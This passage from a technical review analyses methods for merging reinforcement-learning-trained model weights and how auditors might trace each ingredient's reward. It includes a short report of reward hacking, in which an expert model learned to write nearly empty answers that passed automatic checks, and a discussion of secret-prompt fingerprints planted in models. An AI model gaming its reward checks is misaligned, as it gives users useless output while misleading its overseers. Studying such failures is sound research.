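Yuan and colleagues' remedy, Reinforced Agent Merging (RAM), first counts how many agents changed each weight by more than 0.00001. If no agent did, the weight keeps its starting value. If only one did, RAM keeps that agent's change at full size. If several did, RAM averages the changes from those agents only. For example, if two agents change three weights by (2, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 1), ordinary averaging gives changes of (1, 1, 1), while RAM gives (2, 2, 1).

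A second version, RAM+, enlarges the unique changes to make up for what an agent loses when its shared changes are averaged. It multiplies agent t's unique changes by

λₜ = 1 + r · min(ρₜ, α)

where ρₜ is the number of the agent's shared changes divided by the number of its unique ones. Yuan and colleagues derive this by assuming that averaging removes a fraction r of the benefit of the shared changes, and that each changed weight matters equally. The unique changes must then supply r · ρₜ times their usual benefit on top. The cap α prevents extreme values. With r = 0.1 and α = 2, the coding agent's ratio of about 15 gets cut to 2, so its unique changes grow by 20%. The memory agent's grow by about 11%.

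The paper compares the merged models on four scores in each of the three areas:

| Model | Average of the twelve scores |
|---|---|
| Shared start | 48.7 |
| Adding the deltas with task arithmetic | 58.3 |
| Best earlier method | 63.3 |
| RAM | 64.8 |
| RAM+ | 66.6 |

The best earlier method, a version of DARE, randomly drops some weight changes and enlarges the rest before adding them. The three specialists average 64.4 when each is tested only in its own area. RAM roughly matches that average with a single model, and RAM+ slightly exceeds it.

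RAM+'s lead is less certain than it looks in the table. Its largest gain over a specialist, from 58.33 to 70.83 on one tool-use test, is consistent with three more correct answers out of 24. This test accounts for about half of RAM+'s lead over the specialists. RAM+ also did best on these tests at r = 0.1, while the other values of r averaged between 64.8 and 65.8. If r was chosen using these tests, the results overstate RAM+'s advantage.

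Keeping unique changes at full strength may weaken the model's other abilities. Yuan and colleagues also merged three agents built on the smaller Llama-3.2-3B and tested how well the merged model followed general instructions. On one of the four measures, accuracy fell by 1.1 points with task arithmetic, 2.5 with RAM and 3.7 with RAM+. It fell by 11 points with TIES, an older method that trims small changes and settles sign conflicts by vote.

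Wu and colleagues say that RAM doesn't carry over to their mathematics models because the agents it was designed for have much denser deltas. This is true of the tool and memory agents, but the coding agent, with 3.2% of its weights changed, is sparser than any model Wu and colleagues list, so density can't fully explain the difference. It may matter more that the agents learned separate jobs, while the mathematics models had to combine two ways of doing the same job. A rewarded soup for summaries is closer to the mathematics models in this respect.

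The specialists' scores also show that a label can be a poor guide to what training improved. On LiveBench, a coding test, the memory agent got 39.3% of the programs right, compared with 37.7% for the coding agent and 28.4% for the model they both started from. An auditor who attributed every improvement in code to the coding delta would miss the memory agent's gain.

### Information erasure and interference

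RAM starts from the idea that merging weakens individual changes. In *Localizing Task Information for Improved Model Merging and Compression*, Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2024) asked whether merging destroys the information in those changes. They gave two possible explanations for why merged models lose accuracy. One is information erasure, where the sum of the deltas no longer contains what a task needs. The other is task interference, where the information survives but the other deltas prevent the network from using it.

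A control experiment on eight image classification tasks tested whether overlapping weight changes cause the accuracy loss from merging. Before training, each weight in the model was randomly assigned to one task, and during training each task could change only its own weights. The tasks' weight changes therefore couldn't overlap, and adding them together left each one intact. If overlap caused the loss, this should have prevented it, but the merged model kept 76.6% of the specialists' accuracy, almost the same as the 77.0% it kept after ordinary training.

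The control shows that deltas can disrupt one another even when they share no weights, because a change in one part of a network alters the activations that reach other parts. Uniqueness alone therefore can't explain why the changes unique to each of Yuan and colleagues' three agents did little harm to the other tasks, and the result may not hold for other agents. Wang and colleagues merged more deltas, from supervised training on images, and either difference might explain why their deltas interfered more.

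After ordinary training, the deltas do overlap, and Wang and colleagues had to find out how much of each one survives in the sum. Their method computes a mask for each task, a list of ones and zeros that says which parts of the summed delta to keep. For task t, the mask keeps a weight if

|τₜ| ≥ λₜ · |τ_sum − τₜ|

Here τₜ is the task's change to that weight, and τ_sum − τₜ is the other tasks' combined change. With λₜ = 1, this choice brings the masked sum as close as possible to the task's original delta in total absolute difference. In practice, λₜ is tuned on the task's validation data. Adding the masked sum to the shared starting weights gives an approximate copy of the specialist.

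The deltas from the earlier example, (2, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 1), sum to (2, 2, 2). For the first delta, the rule compares 2 with 0, 0 with 2, and 1 with 1, which gives the mask (1, 0, 1). Applying this mask to the sum returns (2, 0, 2). The first two values are right, but the third is twice too large because both deltas changed that weight and the mask can only keep or drop the total.

The approximation worked very well in image classifiers. The table gives average accuracies for the smallest version of CLIP and for the language model T5-large. The simpler mask keeps the largest 10% of changes for each task.

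| Model | CLIP, 8 tasks | CLIP, 20 tasks | T5, 11 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared start | 48.4% | 56.1% | 36.9% |
| Merged, no mask | 70.8% | 60.6% | 63.6% |
| Merged, simpler mask | 86.8% | 75.3% | 69.8% |
| Merged, Wang and colleagues' mask | 92.6% | 90.6% | 76.5% |
| Separate specialists | 92.8% | 91.3% | 78.7% |

The masked models kept over 99% of the specialists' accuracy on both sets of image tasks and 96% on the eleven language tasks. These percentages are high partly because the shared starting model already gets many answers right. The masks preserved 98% of the improvement from fine-tuning on the twenty image tasks and 95% on the language tasks.

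### How much of the record is in the mask?

Wang and colleagues' experiment supports the claim that the summed delta and the masks together preserve enough information to restore the accuracy. It doesn't establish their broader conclusion that the summed delta preserves all the information in the original models. The rule computes each mask from the original delta, so the mask also carries information about that delta.

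In the small example, the deltas (2, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2) give the same merged model as the first pair. Their masks are (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and applying these masks to the sum recovers the deltas exactly. Only the masks distinguish this pair from the first. An auditor without them cannot tell from the sum alone which of the eight possible masks is right.

In a larger hypothetical example, every change in eight deltas is an independent draw from the same normal distribution. The sum of the deltas has a cosine similarity of 0.35 with each of them, and applying the mask with λₜ = 1 raises this to 0.58. This mask keeps a value only where it has the same sign as the original change and is at most twice as large. If the sum is replaced with random numbers of the same typical size, unrelated to the deltas, masking raises their similarity to the first delta from zero to 0.50. Most of the resemblance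 in this example therefore comes from the mask.

Real deltas aren't normally distributed, and cosine similarity doesn't determine accuracy, so these figures don't estimate how much Wang and colleagues' masks contributed. They do suggest a control, in which a researcher builds the mask for one task in the usual way but applies the rule to random numbers or to the sum of the other seven deltas. If accuracy stayed high, the original sum would account for little of it. The simpler mask in the table is only a partial check because it also comes from the original deltas. It recovered about 55% of the improvement on twenty image tasks, compared with 98% for the full rule, so choosing positions by size alone isn't enough.

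The storage figures also show the division. For each weight, the summed delta takes 32 bits and the twenty masks take another 20. That total of 52 bits is far less than the 640 needed for twenty separate deltas, but more than a third of what the method stores about the tasks is in the masks.

The tasks in these experiments also had different inputs. Someone classifying a photograph of a car can apply the mask for cars, and the experiments don't test whether the restored car model keeps any behavior from the digit delta. When two rewards apply to the same summaries, an auditor would want to know whether the model restored for one reward keeps behavior from the other. In the small example, the restored first delta contains an extra 1 that came from the second. If that weight makes the model mention arrests, the restored completeness model would mention them too often, and the auditor might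 attribute the whole effect to completeness when half of it is due to faithfulness.

Even if a set of weights is enough to restore an ability, the ability may also be stored in others. *ResMerge* (2026) split each reinforcement learning delta into its strongest singular directions and the remainder, and either part alone could recover the ability the full delta had taught. A mask that restores completeness might therefore leave out other changes that could do the same, so removing the selected weights from a merge might not remove the behaviour.

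Wang and colleagues also use the masks to choose which weights to keep when merging. They found that some weights appear in only one task's mask and some in none, and their method, Consensus Merging, deletes both kinds. For twenty tasks on a larger CLIP model, this raised the merged model's accuracy from 74.0% to 78.9%.

This is nearly the opposite of what RAM does. In the small example, Consensus Merging would keep only the third weight and return (0, 0, 2), before any scaling, while RAM returns (2, 2, 1). Each method did well in its own setting. Unique changes may do more harm when there are twenty tasks, because each change helps one task and can disturb nineteen others. The methods also define uniqueness differently. RAM treats a change as unique only if no other agent changed that weight, while Consensus Merging looks for a change that is large compared with the rest. The choice matters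 to an auditor because Consensus Merging removes the changes that would be easiest to trace to one objective.

### Adding back what the merge left out

*HR-Merge* adds back part of each task's residual instead of masking the sum. Restoring a whole residual would reproduce the original specialist, but a small part was enough to recover most of the lost accuracy in the test with eight image classifiers. The merged model alone averaged 93.3% of the specialists' accuracy. Restoring the largest 10% of a task's residual raised that share to 99.1%, and restoring 20% raised it to 99.8%.

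Each of those tests restored only one task. When a restored task was paired with another task, accuracy on the other task fell in all 56 pairings, by 11.7 points on average. Restoring the residual for handwritten digits lowered accuracy on traffic signs by 27.9 points.

To improve all tasks in a single model, the full method gives more weight to the residuals of tasks that lost the most accuracy. It merges these weighted residuals with the same procedure as before and adds the result at a strength chosen on validation data. If no strength helps, the merged model is left unchanged. In the eight-task example, accuracy rose from 93.3% to 93.9% of the specialists' level. Correcting one task at a time could recover almost six points, so the single model achieved only about a tenth of that gain.

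The gain on language tasks was similarly modest. On six tests of whether one sentence follows from another, adapters for LLaMA-3 8B merged with TIES kept 93.3% of the specialists' accuracy, and refinement raised this to 94.3%. Most of the gain came from one test, where the score rose from 83.6% to 90.0%. The best alternative merging method reached 94.2% without refinement, only 0.1 points lower.

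For an equal mixture of two rewards, the residuals have a simple form. The merge is ½(τ₁ + τ₂), so what it leaves out of the first delta is

τ₁ − ½(τ₁ + τ₂) = ½(τ₁ − τ₂)

and what it leaves out of the second is ½(τ₂ − τ₁), the exact opposite. With (2, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 1), the residuals are (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0). Whatever a developer adds back for completeness, she takes away from faithfulness. If she averages the residuals with unequal weights and adds the result, she only moves along the line between the two models, which she could have done by changing λ. For a plain rewarded soup with two rewards, then, what the merge left out is the trade-off itself. A merging method that trims changes or resolves conflicts could produce a different result.

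### What each method needs

All these findings require information from outside the merged weights. The table assumes that the shared start is available.

| Finding or method | Needed to produce it | Needed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Share of weights each reward changed | Each separate delta | Nothing |
| Changes unique to one reward | Every delta in the merge | A map of who changed what |
| RAM | Every delta | Nothing |
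| Masked recovery of a specialist | The original delta, the sum and validation data | The mask |
| Residual recovery of a specialist | The original delta | The chosen part of the residual |
| *HR-Merge*'s single model | Every delta and validation scores | Nothing |

With little extra work, a developer using RAM could leave a partial record of what each agent changed. Each unique change in the merged model comes from one agent, multiplied by a known scaling factor. If the developer published the scaling factors and a map of which agents changed each weight, an auditor could recover the unique changes exactly. These make up 40.8% of the weights the tool agent changed. Without the map, the auditor would see the values but not know which agent each came from.

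Masks don't save space for rewarded soups trained with LoRA. At one bit per weight, a mask for a matrix of width 4,096 takes eight times as much space as a rank-8 adapter stored in 32-bit numbers, and it only approximates the adapter's effect.

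## Released models: who averages reward-trained weights, and whether the ingredients can be traced

Several developers have released models that they made by merging copies trained separately with reinforcement learning. They usually aim to combine skills, such as searching the web and playing games, in one model. The developer chooses the coefficients before release, so users can't adjust the mixture as they could in a rewarded soup.

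### Ingredients with different jobs

*UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes an agent that operates computers and phones, mostly through screenshots, clicks and key presses. Its developers started several reinforcement learning runs from one supervised checkpoint and averaged the resulting weights, using non-negative coefficients that sum to one. The runs differed in domain and reward. A script checked the outcome of games, a language model compared the agent's answers to web searches with reference answers, and UI-TARS-2 itself judged success on other web tasks from the text history and the last five screenshots.

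The developers considered joint training on all these domains too unstable and expensive. They report that the merged model does almost as well as the best specialist in each domain, but their section on merging gives no scores or coefficients. Yuan and colleagues argue that simple averaging of such agents causes signal dilution, although the three agents they tested were not the ones merged here.

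Even with the separate deltas, an auditor would have to be careful with the labels, because a delta labelled "task success" also came from rewarding some failures. On 300 human-labelled attempts, the judge for web tasks had an F1 score of 83.8 (a measure that reflects both missed and false successes), and it passed failed attempts fairly often. The developers think this did little harm, because failed attempts also contain correct steps.

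*UI-Venus-1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar kind of agent, made by merging three specialist models. One learned to locate items on a screen and was rewarded for pointing inside the right box. The other two learned to use websites and phone apps, respectively, under nearly the same reward design, so they differ mainly in domain. The developers merged the models with TIES, which uses a vote to resolve conflicts between the signs of their weight changes. The table compares the merged models with the specialists.

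| Model size | Locating items, before and after merging | Phone tasks, before and after merging |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion weights | 59.0% and 57.7% | 59.8% and 55.6% |
| 8 billion | 70.0% and 68.4% | 72.7% and 73.7% |
| 30 billion | 71.0% and 69.6% | 75.5% and 77.6% |

For the largest model, plain averaging scored 68.1% and 73.2%, below TIES on both tests. The phone test has 116 tasks, so the gain from 75.5% to 77.6% is only two or three tasks.

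### Merging twice, then training again

Cohere merged on a larger scale, as *Command A* (2025) describes. From one instruction-following model, it trained six supervised experts, for code, safety, retrieval, mathematics, multilingual text and long documents, and averaged them. From that average it trained six more experts in the same areas, using checkable rewards for mathematics and code and preference pairs for safety and multilingual text. It averaged these too, then "polished" the result with further supervised, preference and reinforcement training. The final weights are therefore

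θ = θ₀ + Σ aᵢτᵢ + Σ bⱼδⱼ + p

where θ₀ is the instruction-following model, τᵢ are the supervised deltas, δⱼ are the later deltas, measured from the first average, and p is the change from polishing. Some ingredients differed only in settings. For the multilingual expert, averaging several supervised runs with different random seeds helped slightly, which is a model soup inside the larger merge.

Cohere tuned the coefficients by hand, raising an expert's share when its domain scored poorly. This usually helped that domain, but its effect on the others was hard to predict. The description of the search doesn't give the final values. Cohere also built merges with one expert left out, to find experts that harmed the rest. An auditor could use the same test, but leaving out an expert also raises the others' shares, because Cohere's coefficients must add up to one.

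The experts' names only partly describe their objectives. Each expert's training included a little data from other domains so that the experts would merge well. The safety expert learned from helpfulness preferences and supervised safety examples, weighted equally. Cohere also found that polishing contributed most to the model's ability to respond both safely and helpfully. An auditor who looked for the source of a refusal only in the safety delta could easily miss it.

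### A merge with separate rewards

Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026), in *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, describe the closest match to the separate-reward design. Their company, T-Tech, wanted one model for more than 200 internal applications, mostly in Russian. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on all its intended uses, then used GRPO to train three copies as experts, each with its own reward. The general expert's reward came from a reward model, with a penalty for length. The instruction expert's reward came from automatic checks, with a correction from a reward model. The function-calling expert, which learned to call software tools, received a reward of 1 for exactly matching the correct call and 0 otherwise.

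| Model | In-house requests | Following instructions | Function calls in Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared start | 66.0 | 0.787 | 58.2 |
| General expert | 70.7 | 0.773 | 55.6 |
| Instruction expert | 64.3 | 0.827 | 59.8 |
| Function-calling expert | 62.7 | 0.784 | 66.7 |
| Merged model | 69.6 | 0.799 | 66.0 |
| Joint training | 70.3 | 0.770 | 60.9 |

The merged model kept about 91% of the function-calling expert's gain and 75% of the general expert's, but only 30% of the instruction expert's. Joint training from the same starting point did slightly better than the merge on in-house requests and worse on the other two tests. A second joint run, which started from the general expert and used 1.7 times the training budget, roughly matched the merge, but averaging avoided a search for the right mixture of training data. T-Tech's merged model now handles half of the company's platform traffic,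 about 116 million requests a month.

Tsymboi and colleagues merged with spherical linear interpolation (SLERP), which moves from one set of weights to another along an arc instead of a straight line:

θ = [sin((1 − t)Ω)/sin Ω] · θ₁ + [sin(tΩ)/sin Ω] · θ₂

Here Ω is the angle between the two sets of weights and t sets the mixture. They merged the instruction and function-calling experts first, then added the general expert. Every other order did worse by more than the variation they saw between checkpoints.

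They attribute this to SLERP, which gives different results in different orders. But the angle between copies fine-tuned from one model is usually very small. At 0.01 radians, a t of 0.2 gives the second model a coefficient only three millionths above 0.2, so SLERP is almost a plain average. Plain averaging in stages also depends on the order if each stage keeps its coefficient. If the first stage mixes two experts equally and the second gives a third expert 0.2, the shares are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and changing the order changes which expert gets the smallest share. This probably explains more of the difference than SLERP's interpolation along an arc does.

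### From merging to distillation

Many developers now combine their specialists by distillation instead. In multi-teacher on-policy distillation, a student model writes an answer and a specialist, chosen by the subject of the prompt, assesses every token. *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) gives the signal for a token as

log π_teacher(token) − log π_student(token)

which is positive when the teacher considers the token more likely than the student does. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), DeepSeek-V4 used more than ten teachers, and MiMo-V2-Flash also consolidated its specialists by distillation. *Motif 3* (2026) reports seven teachers and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) two, one for reasoning and agentic tasks and one for helpfulness and safety. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) explains the choice much as UI-TARS-2's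 developers explained merging: joint training has to reconcile competing updates. Training on one domain after another, it adds, risks making the result depend on the order.

Distillation hasn't replaced merging entirely. T-Tech's merge also dates from 2026, and some developers use both methods. In *Beyond Policy Discrepancy* (2026), Yang, Wang and colleagues merge specialists trained with reinforcement learning to make the student's starting weights. They then distill the specialists into the student, with less supervision where it has caught up. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) follows the same two steps with five specialists in images and text.

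In distillation, the student's training produces a single delta. The developer may keep the teachers, but the student's delta is not a weighted sum of theirs. The student learns from the teachers' predictions, and models with different weights can make the same predictions. An auditor therefore has no reason to expect least squares to recover the teachers, and subtracting a teacher's delta from the student wouldn't give the model that distillation without that teacher would have produced. If the student started from a merge, its final delta is the weighted sum of the specialists' deltas plus the change from distillation, much like Command A after polishing.

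The developer can keep a different record, the list of prompts that each teacher supervised. For MNN-Pocket, a label from the source dataset determines each example's teacher. If the student learned to match its mathematics teacher perfectly on mathematics prompts, the log-ratio readout would give the same result for the student and the teacher on those prompts. But the list doesn't show how much each teacher changed the student. In *Beyond Teacher Assignment*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that feedback on instruction following was several times more spread out than feedback on mathematics and dominated the student's updates. A habit in the student's mathematics answers could therefore come from the instruction teacher.

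*Motif 3* does not use the original rewards at this stage, so they affect the student only through the teachers' predictions. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) trains its student on the difference between each specialist's log-probability and that of a base model. This difference resembles the log-ratio that reveals a reward, but the base model predates instruction tuning, so the difference includes the effect of instruction tuning as well as the specialist's own training.

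Choosing the teacher by subject also wouldn't help a developer balance completeness against faithfulness, because both apply to every article. The developer could mix feedback from two teachers on each article, but would have to fix the proportions before training the student, as in scalarised training. Distillation can replace merging for specialists in different subjects, but adjusting the trade-off after training, as a rewarded soup allows, still requires separate deltas or models.

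### Finding an ingredient from outside

Song and Zheng say toolkits such as MergeKit have opened model merging to people who don't know the algorithms well. A developer might therefore want to find out whether somebody else's model contains theirs.

If the weights are public and both models have the same known start, the developer can compare the two deltas. For perpendicular deltas of equal length, the cosine similarity between ingredient i and the merged delta is

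λᵢ / √(Σ λⱼ²)

With coefficients of 0.9 and 0.1, the two ingredients have similarity scores of 0.99 and 0.11. With equal coefficients, the similarity falls slowly, in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of ingredients. An unrelated delta scores zero.

Real deltas may share a common change s, which can produce false alarms. Suppose s accounts for half the squared length of every delta, and the remaining parts are perpendicular. In an equal merge of two, each true ingredient scores 0.87. A third delta that was never in the merge scores 0.58, the same as a true ingredient in a merge of three unrelated deltas. The developer should therefore also test deltas from the same starting model that certainly weren't used, to see how high they score.

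The merging method and later training cause other errors. If two deltas change a weight by +0.12 and −0.02, an equal average moves it by 0.05, while TIES moves it by 0.12 because it keeps only changes with the winning sign, here positive. The merged delta is then no longer a weighted sum with one coefficient per ingredient, so a poor least-squares fit doesn't prove that another model was involved. Later training can also distort the coefficients. If the merge gave two perpendicular deltas 0.5 each and later training added another 0.2 of the first, the fit would give 0.7 and 0.5.

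When the weights are private, the developer needs a fingerprint planted in advance, such as a secret answer that the model has learned to give to a secret prompt. Whether the fingerprint survives a merge depends strongly on the coefficient. In an idealised example, the log-odds of the secret answer are −12 in the shared starting model and +12 in the fingerprinted model, the effects of the deltas on the log-odds add up, and no other ingredient affects the answer.

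| Ingredients, equal coefficients | Similarity of the deltas | Chance of the secret answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.58 | 1.8% |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.07% |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.007% |

These are calculations, not measured detection rates, but they show why one test can fail while the other still works. With three ingredients, someone who asks the secret question once will probably see nothing unusual. Access to the model's probabilities would help, because even with ten ingredients the secret answer is eleven times as likely as it is in the shared starting model. A distilled student model is unlikely to learn the fingerprint unless its training includes the secret prompt or a similar one.

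### An ingredient isn't an explanation

A successful tracing test shows that a model was included in the merge, but not that the reward it was trained on caused a particular behavior. T-Tech's merged model sometimes made formatting errors in function calls, which Tsymboi and colleagues describe as drift after interpolation. Tracing all three experts wouldn't explain these errors, because merging may have caused them.

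In the same project, the instruction expert began during training to write nearly empty answers that passed the automatic checks, and the function-calling expert tended to call a tool when in doubt. Because each run had its own reward, the developers could trace each habit to a flaw in one reward and test a fix before merging.

For the function-calling expert, they kept the reward the same but changed the data, adding cases where no available tool was suitable. These made up 10% of the examples that called for a written reply. In a test on English prompts, the share of such cases that the model handled correctly rose from 78.3% to 88.5%. The habit therefore depended on both the reward and the training examples, and an auditor who had kept only the definition of the reward would have missed the effect of the examples.

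### What developers record

For a later audit, a developer would have to keep the shared start, every delta, the reward definitions with their training prompts, the coefficients, the order of merges and any changes made after the last merge. With these, an auditor could rebuild the model with one ingredient missing. The developers' own reports document the rewards and merges to different degrees:

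| Model | Rewards | Coefficients | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-2 | Types of reward for each domain | Formula without values | One merge |
| Command A | Training method for each domain | Search method without values | Two merges, then polishing |
| UI-Venus-1.5 | Formulas | Formula without values | One merge |
| T-Tech's model | Functions, settings and corrections | Some values | Two merges, no polishing |

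All four reports describe the shared starting point, but none of their accounts of merging mentions publishing the separate specialists. T-Tech released a single merged checkpoint, trained with the same recipe but without internal data. In *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes*, all five specialists descend from one base model, but two had extra supervised training on several domains before reinforcement learning. Subtracting the base model's weights from those two would capture the effects of both kinds of training, so an auditor would also need their checkpoints from just before reinforcement learning.

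T-Tech's record is fuller but still incomplete. Tsymboi and colleagues give the second merge a coefficient of 0.8 but don't specify whether the general expert or the other two received the larger share. Their results with different merge orders don't settle the question. Function calling did worst when its expert was merged last, which suggests that the last expert got 0.2, but in-house requests did best when the general expert was merged last, which suggests that it got 0.8. An auditor with the three experts' weights could find the answer by least squares.
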